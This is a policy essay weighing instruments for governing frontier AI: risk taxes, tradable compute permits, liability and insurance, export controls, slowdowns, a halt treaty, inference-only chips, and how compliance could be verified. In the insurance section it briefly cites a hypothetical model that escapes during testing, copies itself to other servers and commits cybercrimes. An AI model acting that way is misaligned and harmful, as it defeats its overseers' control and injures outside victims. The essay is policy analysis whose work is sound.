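Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, proposes a "risk tax" in his *Foreign Affairs* essay "The AI Trilemma". In The Spillover's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he explains that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. A tax would appeal to these policymakers because it doesn't stop anyone from building anything. It also takes money from developers,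 whereas a licence would delay them, and they have less time to spare than money.

A tax on risk falls due before any harm has happened, so someone has to assess each developer's risk. If auditors do this, the tax is only as accurate as their audits. If the government taxes computing or revenue instead, it is taxing size rather than risk. A tax takes up little of developers' time, but a company with plenty of money and a narrow lead may pay it and carry on at the same speed. A rate high enough to slow that company would also slow it relative to its Chinese rivals, which would bring back the trilemma.

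Faivre and Cen's more modest case for taxing AI holds despite these objections, because even a tax at the wrong rate raises money, and regulators are short of it. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. Governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Such a tax would pay for other instruments and needn't deter anything itself, but the legislature would have to reserve the money for oversight to prevent it from being spent elsewhere.

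### Tradable permits for computing

With tradable permits, a government limits the total amount of an activity and lets firms buy and sell the right to a share of it. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes doing this for frontier training. According to Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, computing is even easier to measure than carbon, since cloud companies already log and bill it by the hour. His scheme works like this:

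1. A regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability.
2. It caps the computing available for those runs in a given period and issues permits, for example by auction.
3. Independent evaluators examine each developer, and their findings inform a risk multiplier.
4. The developer must hold permits for the computing it uses, multiplied by that number.
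5. Developers trade permits with each other.
6. The regulator audits at random, with penalties that rise for repeated breaches.

If one permit covers 10^24 FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 100 units. At $200,000 per permit, a developer with a multiplier of 0.8 needs 80 permits and pays $16 million, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs 150 and pays $30 million. The price and multipliers are invented. The second developer would save money if safeguards that lowered its multiplier to 0.8 cost less than $14 million, and it could choose the cheapest ones that satisfied the evaluators.

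That $14 million depends on the price of permits and need not reflect the harm that the safeguards prevent. If the safeguards cost $20 million, the developer won't buy them, even if they prevent $100 million of expected harm.

The multiplier also changes how much computing the cap allows. With 1,000 permits in circulation, developers can use 1,250 units of computing if they all have a multiplier of 0.8, but only 667 if they all have 1.5. Generous evaluators would loosen the limit on frontier training without any official deciding to do so.

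Much therefore depends on who sets the multiplier, and on what evidence. Christoph says that independent evaluations should inform it but doesn't say who would turn an evaluation into a number. Multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5 imply that one developer's computing is nearly twice as dangerous as another's, and no existing test measures danger on such a scale. Developers would need permits, like training licences, before there was a model to test, so evaluators would have to judge each developer's security, plans and earlier models. The regulator could charge everyone the high multiplier at first and refund the difference after testing the finished model, which would at least base the final price on that model.

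Christoph compares his scheme to the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks held little capital against mortgage securities that rating agencies, paid by the issuers, had graded as very safe. AI evaluators would face the same conflict of interest as auditors, with $14 million at stake in each run.

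Permits based on training compute have the same weakness as compute thresholds. Training compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), and Christoph includes the multiplier to correct for this. But the multiplier depends on measuring danger, which regulators do badly, even though they can measure compute well.

Regulators can let factories trade carbon permits freely because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it. The same may not be true of computation used to train AI. At a given multiplier, ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP would need the same number of permits as one run of 10^27 FLOP. If the danger comes mainly from the single most capable model, the large run is much worse, and trading would help a rich company collect the permits for it. A regulator could fix this with a multiplier that rises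 with the size of the run, or with a separate limit on the size of any one run.

Whether efficiency gains help or undermine a permit market depends on its purpose. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market to make AI more efficient and reduce its emissions, so getting the same ability from less computing serves its aim. The same gain is a loophole in Christoph's permit market, as it is under compute thresholds.

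Christoph wants enforcement to make compliance cheaper than evasion, which requires severe penalties. If a developer that avoids buying $30 million of permits has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $300 million. He also acknowledges that developers may split up their runs to stay below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private innovation. He argues that imperfect pricing is still better than none. This is probably right if the multiplier is roughly accurate, but if it isn't, the scheme rewards developers for pleasing evaluators.

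### Choosing between a price and a cap

A tax fixes the price of an activity and lets the quantity vary, while a cap does the reverse. A regulator with full information could get the same result from either. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) works out which does better when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost firms.

Weitzman treats the thing to be regulated as a good, such as clean air. For AI, it could be restraint, meaning computing that developers leave unused or models they hold back. Each extra unit of restraint costs developers more than the last, and each is worth less to the public than the last. Suppose restraint turns out to be more expensive than the regulator expected. Under a tax, developers restrain themselves less and pay more tax, which saves them costs but leaves the public in more danger. Under a cap, they restrain themselves as much as planned, whatever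 it costs. Weitzman's formula compares the two:

advantage of the price = σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the cost shock, which is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost. The slope c is how fast the marginal cost of restraint rises, and b is how fast its marginal benefit falls. The formula subtracts an average loss from an average gain. The gain, σ²/(2c), is what developers save by adjusting to their true costs. The loss, σ²b/(2c²), is the damage from the wrong amount of restraint.

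If σ² is 4 and c is 1, the gain is 2. When b is 0.5, the loss is 1, so the price is better by 1. When b is 3, the loss is 6 and the formula gives −4, so the cap is better by 4. Greater uncertainty about costs widens the difference between the two instruments without changing which is better.

Weitzman gives the example of a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient, but too few might respond, and people would die, so it is better to order the flights. AI resembles the rescue if its danger rises steeply past some point, because falling slightly short on restraint would then be disastrous. In that case, b is large in the formula, which favors a cap over a tax.

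That argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a catastrophe happens once total training passes a threshold that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units. Each unit then adds one percentage point of risk, so the expected benefit of restraint is the same for every unit, b is 0, and the formula favours the tax. If researchers could narrow the range to between 50 and 55, each unit in that range would add 20 points and the units below it would add nothing, so a cap at 50 would be the obvious choice. This argument for a cap therefore requires at least a rough idea of where the threshold is.

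Supporters of quantity limits can still find support elsewhere in Weitzman's paper. His formula assumes that surprises about costs are unrelated to surprises about benefits, so uncertainty about the size of the harm does not affect the choice between a price and a quantity. In AI, the two are probably related. A model that turns out more capable than expected is both more profitable to build and more dangerous, so developers would pay the tax and go ahead just when restraint was most valuable. Weitzman corrects for this with a covariance, a measure of how far the two surprises move together. A covariance of 1 would reduce the price's advantage in the first example from 1 to 0. He also observes that a price can go wrong by an enormous amount when the slopes are uncertain, so he expects cautious planners often to prefer quantities.

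Kang (2026), also titled *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. The regulator in Kang's model knows the average harm per unit of an activity, but not which users cause most of the harm, and wants the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Even if it can use any schedule of charges, it does best with a simple ceiling. A tax mainly discourages the users who care least about the activity, but in the worst case nearly all the harm comes from those who care most. A uniform tax is better if the regulator knows that the users who care most do less harm per unit than the rest.

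It is hard to say which of these describes AI developers. The company most determined to train an enormous AI model may be the most reckless, or it may have the most to lose from an accident. Kang's model also has many small users, whereas a frontier regulator would deal with a handful of companies that it could examine individually.

The small number of companies also matters for Weitzman's comparison. A single price leads firms with lower costs of restraint to restrain themselves more, and this advantage grows with the number of firms whose costs are independent. Frontier developers are few and use similar methods, so their costs probably rise and fall together, which would make the advantage smaller. Trading permits can provide much of the same advantage anyway.

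This analysis does not require governments to choose the same instrument. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends it to several governments whose pollution affects one another, and finds that each does best to apply the original rule to its own costs and benefits. Two governments that agree about the danger of AI could therefore correctly choose different instruments if the cost of restraint rises faster in one country than in the other. The result assumes that the governments' uncertainties are independent, which is doubtful when they are regulating the same technology.

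### Liability and the limit of a firm's wealth

Under liability law, a court assesses the harm after an accident, when it can be measured. Fault-based liability makes a developer pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

Strict liability affects whether a firm does something dangerous as well as how carefully it does it. Suppose a project would earn a developer £5 million and do £10 million of expected harm, and a £2 million safeguard would cut the expected harm to £4 million. Leaving out such a cost-effective safeguard would probably count as negligence, so the developer buys it under either fault-based or strict liability. Under fault-based liability, it owes nothing for the remaining harm and goes ahead for a profit of £3 million. Under strict liability, it expects to pay the remaining £4 million and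 drops the project, which would have left society £1 million worse off. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding what counts as reasonable care in a field with few settled standards.

The main argument against strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm while collecting only part of the benefit. If the project had also given the public £3 million of benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, it would have been worth doing, but strict liability would still have stopped it.

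Both liability rules require an identifiable defendant, and outside researchers could not confidently identify one after the attempted hack in Canada. A law requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do would strengthen both kinds of liability.

A developer that loses in court can pay no more than it has. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the damages it could owe exceed what it can pay. If an activity has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in harm, the expected harm is $500 million. But a firm worth $50 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $50 million. It would refuse to pay $100 million for a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard is worth five times its price.

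The leading developers are worth much more than $50 billion, as Anthropic's flotation showed. But a technology company's value depends largely on the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could wipe out much of that value before any victim collected damages. A developer's limited ability to pay matters most when a small laboratory has a dangerous model, or when the damages from a disaster would exceed the value of any company.

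Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of firms taking less care when they could not have paid for the harm. He also notes that a firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it might buy too much safety, because safety is cheaper for it when the money would otherwise go to its victims. This effect applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, and it matters little when an accident is already very unlikely, as a catastrophe usually is.

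A government can require firms to hold enough assets to pay for an accident, or to insure against one. The theoretical studies that Trout cites suggest that asset requirements may work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when the firm mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

### Insurance as a regulator

Suppose the law made the $50 billion firm insure against the full $500 billion. An insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge at least $500 million. A safeguard that halved the danger would reduce the premium by $250 million, whereas without insurance it would be worth only $25 million to the firm. The firm would then have a reason to buy the safeguard, provided that the insurer could tell whether it worked.

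Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because somebody else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by making customers pay part of any loss, inspecting their practices, refusing to cover careless firms and contesting claims from firms that broke the terms. Insurance reduces harm only if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks but received no funding from it for the research, sets out when that is likely.

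First, insurers can improve safety only where firms would otherwise take too little care. Firms may do so because they are judgment-proof, and Trout finds several other causes in frontier AI: a race for market share, overconfident founders, and safety research that each company underfunds because its rivals would share the benefits. Insurers can sometimes pay for such research together. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

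Insurers add less when a product hurts its own buyers, because losing customers already gives the seller a reason to prevent harm. They can do more about rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face breach, a year later, was a smaller accident of the same general kind.

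Insurers must also be able and willing to supervise their customers, and Trout doubts that they will be by default in frontier AI. He recommends a narrow mandate that makes the major developers insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would provide this cover. The law would forbid a developer from using a "pure captive", an insurer that the developer alone owns, because that amounts to insuring itself. Trout also favours liability without fault, because it gives insurers and their customers fewer chances to escape a claim by legal manoeuvre.

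Critics of regulation by insurance point to cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information. Underpricing is especially tempting when disasters are rare. If a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges far too little has a 98% chance of going 20 years without discovering its mistake, and meanwhile it takes business from more careful competitors. Trout's single insurer would have no competitors to undercut. It would still have to guess the same unknown probability as the tax official, but it would have more reason to guess well because its own money would be at risk. In a mutual, each developer would also have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. However, a few companies that own their insurer could instead agree to be lenient with one another.

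The size of the possible loss is a harder problem, because few insurers, if any, could pay $500 billion. An insurer can therefore be judgment-proof too. If the cover stopped at $20 billion, the correct premium would reflect only $20 million of the $500 million in expected harm. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor operators buy private cover and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, and it caps their total liability. A similar law for AI would give victims a dependable source of compensation, but developers would again have little financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

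Insurance might also crowd out other regulation if legislators treated coverage as proof that someone competent had checked the model. That would be a mistake even with an excellent insurer, because liability insurance covers accidents but not a customer's deliberate attacks. Trout writes, "Insurers will never replace the police." Insurance also can't compensate people for a disaster that leaves no one to make a claim, however accurately it is priced. A government that fears such a disaster has more reason to limit what developers can train.

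## Limits on chips and training, and whether they can be checked

A government can limit AI training by keeping advanced chips out of certain countries, capping the computing power used to train a model, slowing or halting frontier training, or stopping factories from making chips that can train models. These measures rely on frontier training needing an enormous number of chips, which very few factories can make. They don't require officials to estimate the cost of a catastrophe or certify that a finished model is safe. But a country that restrains itself while others carry on may lose its lead, so each government will want to check what the others are doing.

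### Export controls

An export control forbids firms to sell certain goods abroad without their government's permission. The United States has been tightening its controls on sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has responded by restricting exports of critical minerals (Liu and Lee, *Strategic Stalemates*, 2026). The American controls also cover machines that make the chips. McGuire, who worked on the policy under President Biden, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that officials expected AI to improve very quickly and computing power to become far more important.

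China is short of chips. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours controls, cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. It is harder to tell how much of the gap the controls caused, since China was already behind when they began.

Some restricted chips also get past the controls. *The economics of compute export controls* gives an estimate of 140,000 smuggled into China in 2024, and notes that in January 2026 the American government replaced a ban with a tariff and a cap on sales. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls assume officials can tell who is using a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer resells it through a third country, and stop restricted firms from renting the same computing power over the internet. The controls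 do not give officials those abilities.

A more basic limitation of export controls as a safety measure is that they restrain only foreign developers. They might give a country's own developers enough of a lead to slow down safely, but those developers can also use the lead to go faster. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* argues that a blockade might make sense if a few years' delay would let American firms reach superintelligence first, but that loosening the controls may be right if superintelligence is a long way off.

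Controls on finished models are clumsier than controls on chips. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by turning them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. A rule against access by foreign nationals would also shut out many of the people who build the models. Lawfare reports that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born.

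### Slowing down

A slowdown lets a country's own developers continue, but at a lower speed. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

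The letter asks for the ability to slow down but does not say when to use it. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* describes this as a request for a pause button and argues for pressing it.

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", was more specific. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), he proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating "capability checkpoints", and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan the same day. At a checkpoint, developers would presumably have to show that their safeguards were good enough for the next level of ability, so the plan can only be as good as the tests.

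In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would start with a simpler measure, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running finished models. According to Semafor, the group's longer plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, has the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause. The group told Axios for *First look* (2026) that it wants the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

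Current models already help researchers build the next ones, so each generation shortens the time needed to develop its successor. *AI breakout time* therefore argues that if countries wait until AI is more capable before they stop developing it, they will have less time to react when somebody breaks the agreement.

Smaller companies object that a slowdown would protect the leaders. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he says that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze. Four customers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down.

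A law would address the customers' complaint better than Bellamy's, because antitrust law is mainly a problem for private agreements between competitors. Bellamy's complaint depends on how the slowdown is designed. He stays six months behind if all training stops, but he can catch up if developers may train up to a fixed level of ability, because the leaders have to wait at that level.

Other critics expect China to overtake the American AI industry if it slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies. Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies used less computing power, they would lose part of their lead but probably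 not all of it. If they kept developing models at the same speed but released each one six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change.

That is a good reason to doubt that slowing down alone would give China the lead. But holding back releases, like licensing them, does little about accidents during testing. Holding back releases also delays Chinese companies only if they learn mainly from released models rather than from stolen secrets or published research.

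### A treaty to halt frontier training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that could last decades and supply a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft sets its limits far below the point where the authors expect danger:

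- Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site.
- Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal.
- Models that already exist may receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

The ban therefore starts at a hundredth of the amount at which California requires disclosure. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would reach 36 times the ban's threshold, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

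A developer planning a training run in the middle band would have to submit its code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors could refuse approval. This would reassure two governments that don't trust each other, but it would also let each obstruct the other's ordinary research.

Limits on training are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The draft would require governments to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) into a declared facility. Each government would register the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers within 120 days, then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

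The limit of 16 chips fits the limits on training. At their full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second:

- 10^22 FLOP takes about 6.3 × 10^5 seconds, or a week.
- 10^24 FLOP takes about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years.

Real training runs more slowly than this, so an unregistered cluster could not reach the prohibited level in any reasonable time.

Like other compute thresholds, these limits weaken as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in three years the same 16 chips would need 27 days to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

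For this reason the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check compliance by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Few scientists would welcome the ban, but without it the limits on computing would fail within a few years.

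The United States and China would initially form the executive council, each with a veto. Countries outside the agreement would be unable to buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment. A country that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then efforts to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to inspect and to disable. A government that disabled another nuclear power's data centres would be taking a very large risk, so the proposal makes sense only if superintelligence is even more dangerous.

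Scher and colleagues believe the risk justifies a long halt, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable by the standards of any other industry. They expect a pause by the United States alone to last only about six months before a Chinese company catches up, and a pause by both countries without global enforcement to gain perhaps a couple of years. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000, or expects researchers to make AI safe within two years, could accept all their engineering arguments and still reject a halt as long as the one they propose.

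The draft also assumes that existing models are safe enough to leave running, which was easier to believe in 2025 than after the incidents of 2026. This matters because, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor inference as well as training on every cluster large enough to run it. The paper concludes that containing the danger at that stage may be prohibitively difficult.

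### A ban on chips that can train

A working paper of October 2026, by more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, proposes what they call a "hardwired pause". William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of its authors, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*:

1. Chipmakers stop making chips that can train frontier models.
2. They make inference-only chips instead.
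3. Governments register the training chips that already exist and check that nobody is using them for training.
4. Inference-only chips gradually replace the old ones.

An inference-only chip can run existing models efficiently, but it handles the operations needed for training so poorly that even a very large number of these chips would be impractical for training a new frontier model. This would also limit an AI trying to train its own successor. The chip's makers could further restrict it to running models that have passed a safety standard.

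The surest way to build such a chip is to make the model part of the circuit, so that there are no stored weights to adjust. Taalas, a Toronto company, has done this with a small Meta model. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas says its chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but independent testers have not published results. The model has only 8 billion parameters, a fiftieth as many as Meta's largest of the same family, so the chip does not show that the method works for frontier models.

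ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish trade press article, notes that nobody can correct or replace a model built permanently into a chip without making a new chip. If such a model turned out to help attackers, its operator could filter requests and answers but could not retrain it.

The market already rewards efficient inference. OpenAI revealed its own inference chip, Jalapeño, in August. In Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript*, the company's hardware chief explained that inference determines the cost and speed that users experience. But a chip that is excellent at inference can still be capable of training. Companies would have to give up that flexibility deliberately, and they have little reason to while better models keep appearing. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the working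 paper's authors, argues that a pause would make chips built for a single model more attractive.

Their plan deals well with an old objection to pauses. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, describes a "compute overhang", in which chips keep improving during a pause and companies use them all at once when it ends, causing a sudden jump in AI. If factories stop making training chips, the stockpile doesn't grow during the pause, whereas it would keep growing under a cap on training alone.

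It is less certain that a pause could last the proposed ten years. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. If training became three times as efficient every year, the same job would need only two chips after ten years. Efficiency would probably grow more slowly during a pause, because researchers could not run large experiments. If it grew 1.5 times a year, the job would still need about 1,700 chips, which inspectors would have a much better chance of finding. The paper accepts that the possible length of a pause depends on these gains, and a ban on chips does not directly stop them.

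AI can still become more capable after training stops. Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that computing used for inference has become a key driver of AI innovation. During a hardwired pause, companies could let a model work longer on each problem or run many more copies of it.

### What people would give up

Proponents of the hardwired pause argue that it would not crash the American economy, since businesses could keep and extend their use of existing models. This is plausible for a company that sells access to a model, but less so for one that makes training chips, or for people who invested expecting better models. They also warn that the owners of the best existing models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

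The larger loss would be the models that nobody built. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* argues that if AI comes to produce most economic growth, stopping it will be like stopping technology altogether, and compares a pause now to pausing electricity in 1880. A commenter replied that even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, growth would still rise above 5% a year as people applied it to robotics and other work. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because industries usually take years to make full use of a new technology. It supports a short pause better than one lasting decades.

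Any of these schemes would also give power to whoever does the checking. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* summarises a 2024 report in which supporters of chip regulation themselves warn that officials could learn private information from customers' records, commercial secrets could leak, and powerful companies could use the state's new authority for their own ends.

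Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. They would limit abuse by defining the inspectors' authority narrowly and sharing control among several countries. Only people who expect superintelligence soon and expect it to obey its owners will find this argument persuasive. Others will see the agreement as adding surveillance to prevent something that may not happen.

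### What inspectors could see

Chip production is the easiest thing to monitor. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that, unlike data centres, chip factories are hard to hide.

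Chips that have already left the factory are harder to find. Fithian expects sales and tax records to reveal most of them, since a business that buys $10 million of computers will want the tax deduction. But smugglers don't claim deductions, so these records can miss their chips. The 140,000 chips that were reportedly smuggled into China in 2024 had the computing power of about 37,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. That is probably too little to train a model like Astra quickly, even if one buyer could gather them all, but far more than the 16 chips the MIRI draft would allow outside a declared facility.

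Ansari grades 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close they are to use. Governments could employ several of them now, at least in a basic form:

- **Billing records.** Cloud companies' bills show how much computing a customer rents, but not what happens in a developer's own data centres, and one company cannot see what a customer rents from another.
- **Power use.** Large training runs draw a lot of electricity for weeks or months, and infrared cameras can detect the heat of an undeclared site. Neither method can tell AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study measures how often power data would raise a false alarm.
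- **Patterns of activity.** Software can recognise AI training from signs such as network traffic and memory use. It has been 95% accurate where operators cooperated, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators who were trying to hide something.

Know-your-customer rules would require cloud companies to find out who is renting large amounts of computing power and why. The rules need some further work, but they can be developed without new scientific advances.

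The most useful device for a treaty would be a meter inside the chip that counts its operations and resists tampering. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, not catching cheats. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop a secure version, and four more years to get it into enough machines. If they started in January 2027, it would come into wide use between mid-2032 and 2035. Ansari also expects chip production to become less concentrated, so governments may have lost some control over supply by then.

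Methods for checking that a training-capable chip is doing only inference are also unfinished. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, nobody is known to have demonstrated one strict enough to give confidence that it would substantially slow training. The hardwired pause needs such a method in its first years, until the new chips have replaced the old ones.

Human inspectors could do some of the checking. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the United States and China could check compliance without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the main AI companies. Inspectors from both countries could walk around the offices and read, but not alter, staff messages, work logs, code and computing records. According to the article, this should be enough to check detailed rules, such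 as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

If two rival governments agreed to limits on chips and training, inspectors could probably check compliance at companies that both governments know about. A secret project would have no inspectors, and each government would have to let its main rival's agents read the internal messages of its most valuable companies.

Limits on research are the hardest to check from a distance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would screen all requests to an AI model for forbidden research. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, governments could have high confidence in this screening only if they monitored virtually all the relevant clusters. The software also couldn't detect ideas that scientists develop without a computer.

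Ansari finds that the verification methods a treaty most needs are the least mature, but he doesn't conclude that verification is hopeless, because inspectors don't need to make cheating impossible. He suggests the standard used by international nuclear inspectors, that interference should leave evidence. Whether this is good enough depends on how much cheating would matter. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments cannot enforce it. Inspectors who would certainly notice 100,000 chips might never notice 100, so an agreement is safest while dangerous models need the larger number.

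Strictness and ease of checking often go together. A foreign government can watch a factory or count the chips in a building, but it can't easily see whether a developer has become more careful. For most of the milder instruments, it could confirm that a law exists and learn little about whether the law works. On that basis, the instruments rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest for another state to check without inspectors inside the companies:

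| Rank | Instrument | What another state could see | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban on making chips that can train | Factories, lithography machines and supplies | Training chips that already exist |
| 2 | Register of large chip clusters | Chips at declared sites, by visiting and counting | Undeclared clusters |
| 3 | Halt or low cap on training | Power use and activity at large sites | Secret sites, and small runs as algorithms improve |
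| 4 | Export controls | Trade records and seizures | Smuggling and renting over the internet |
| 5 | Tradable permits for computing | The cap, permit sales and large sites | Lenient risk multipliers |
| 6 | Licences | The law and the models on sale | Unlicensed training and lenient reviews |
| 7 | Taxes | The tax rate | Weak collection, or subsidies that return the money |
| 8 | Disclosure and incident reports | Published documents | False or missing information |
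| 9 | Liability and compulsory insurance | Statutes and court judgments | Private settlements, and how much care developers take |
| 10 | Audits | The auditor's published opinion | How thorough or independent the audit was |
| 11 | Shutdown powers | The law and any public order | Whether the switch works and officials would use it |
| 12 | Slowdown with capability checkpoints | Release dates | Models that a company uses only internally |
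| 13 | Voluntary commitments | Public promises | Private terms and quiet breaches |
| 14 | Limits on research | Publications and researchers' careers | Unpublished work |

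## How much agreement there is on which instruments work

Even if a foreign inspector can confirm that a country licenses its AI developers, this is worth little unless licences make AI safer. Experts disagree about whether they do, and about whether most of the other stricter instruments work. The extent of their disagreement is hard to measure because surveys and petitions are often about other questions, such as whether AI is dangerous.

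### What counts as agreement

Agreement on instruments has to be among a particular group, such as AI researchers, economists or the governments that would sign a treaty. Its members have to agree on which instrument to use, whom it would bind, which risk it would reduce, and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. They should also have evidence that a doubter can examine. If every expert backed licences on a hunch, they would agree with one another, but a sceptical government would have little reason to join them.

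The claim that audits would do some good is a weak one, and someone who accepts it can think the same of licences, taxes and insurance. The claim that audits should come before all of these is much stronger. A group can accept the weak claim about a dozen instruments and still not know which to adopt first. Economists' agreement on a carbon price is closer to the strong claim.

Agreement that AI is dangerous is easier to find than agreement on which instruments work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 70%.

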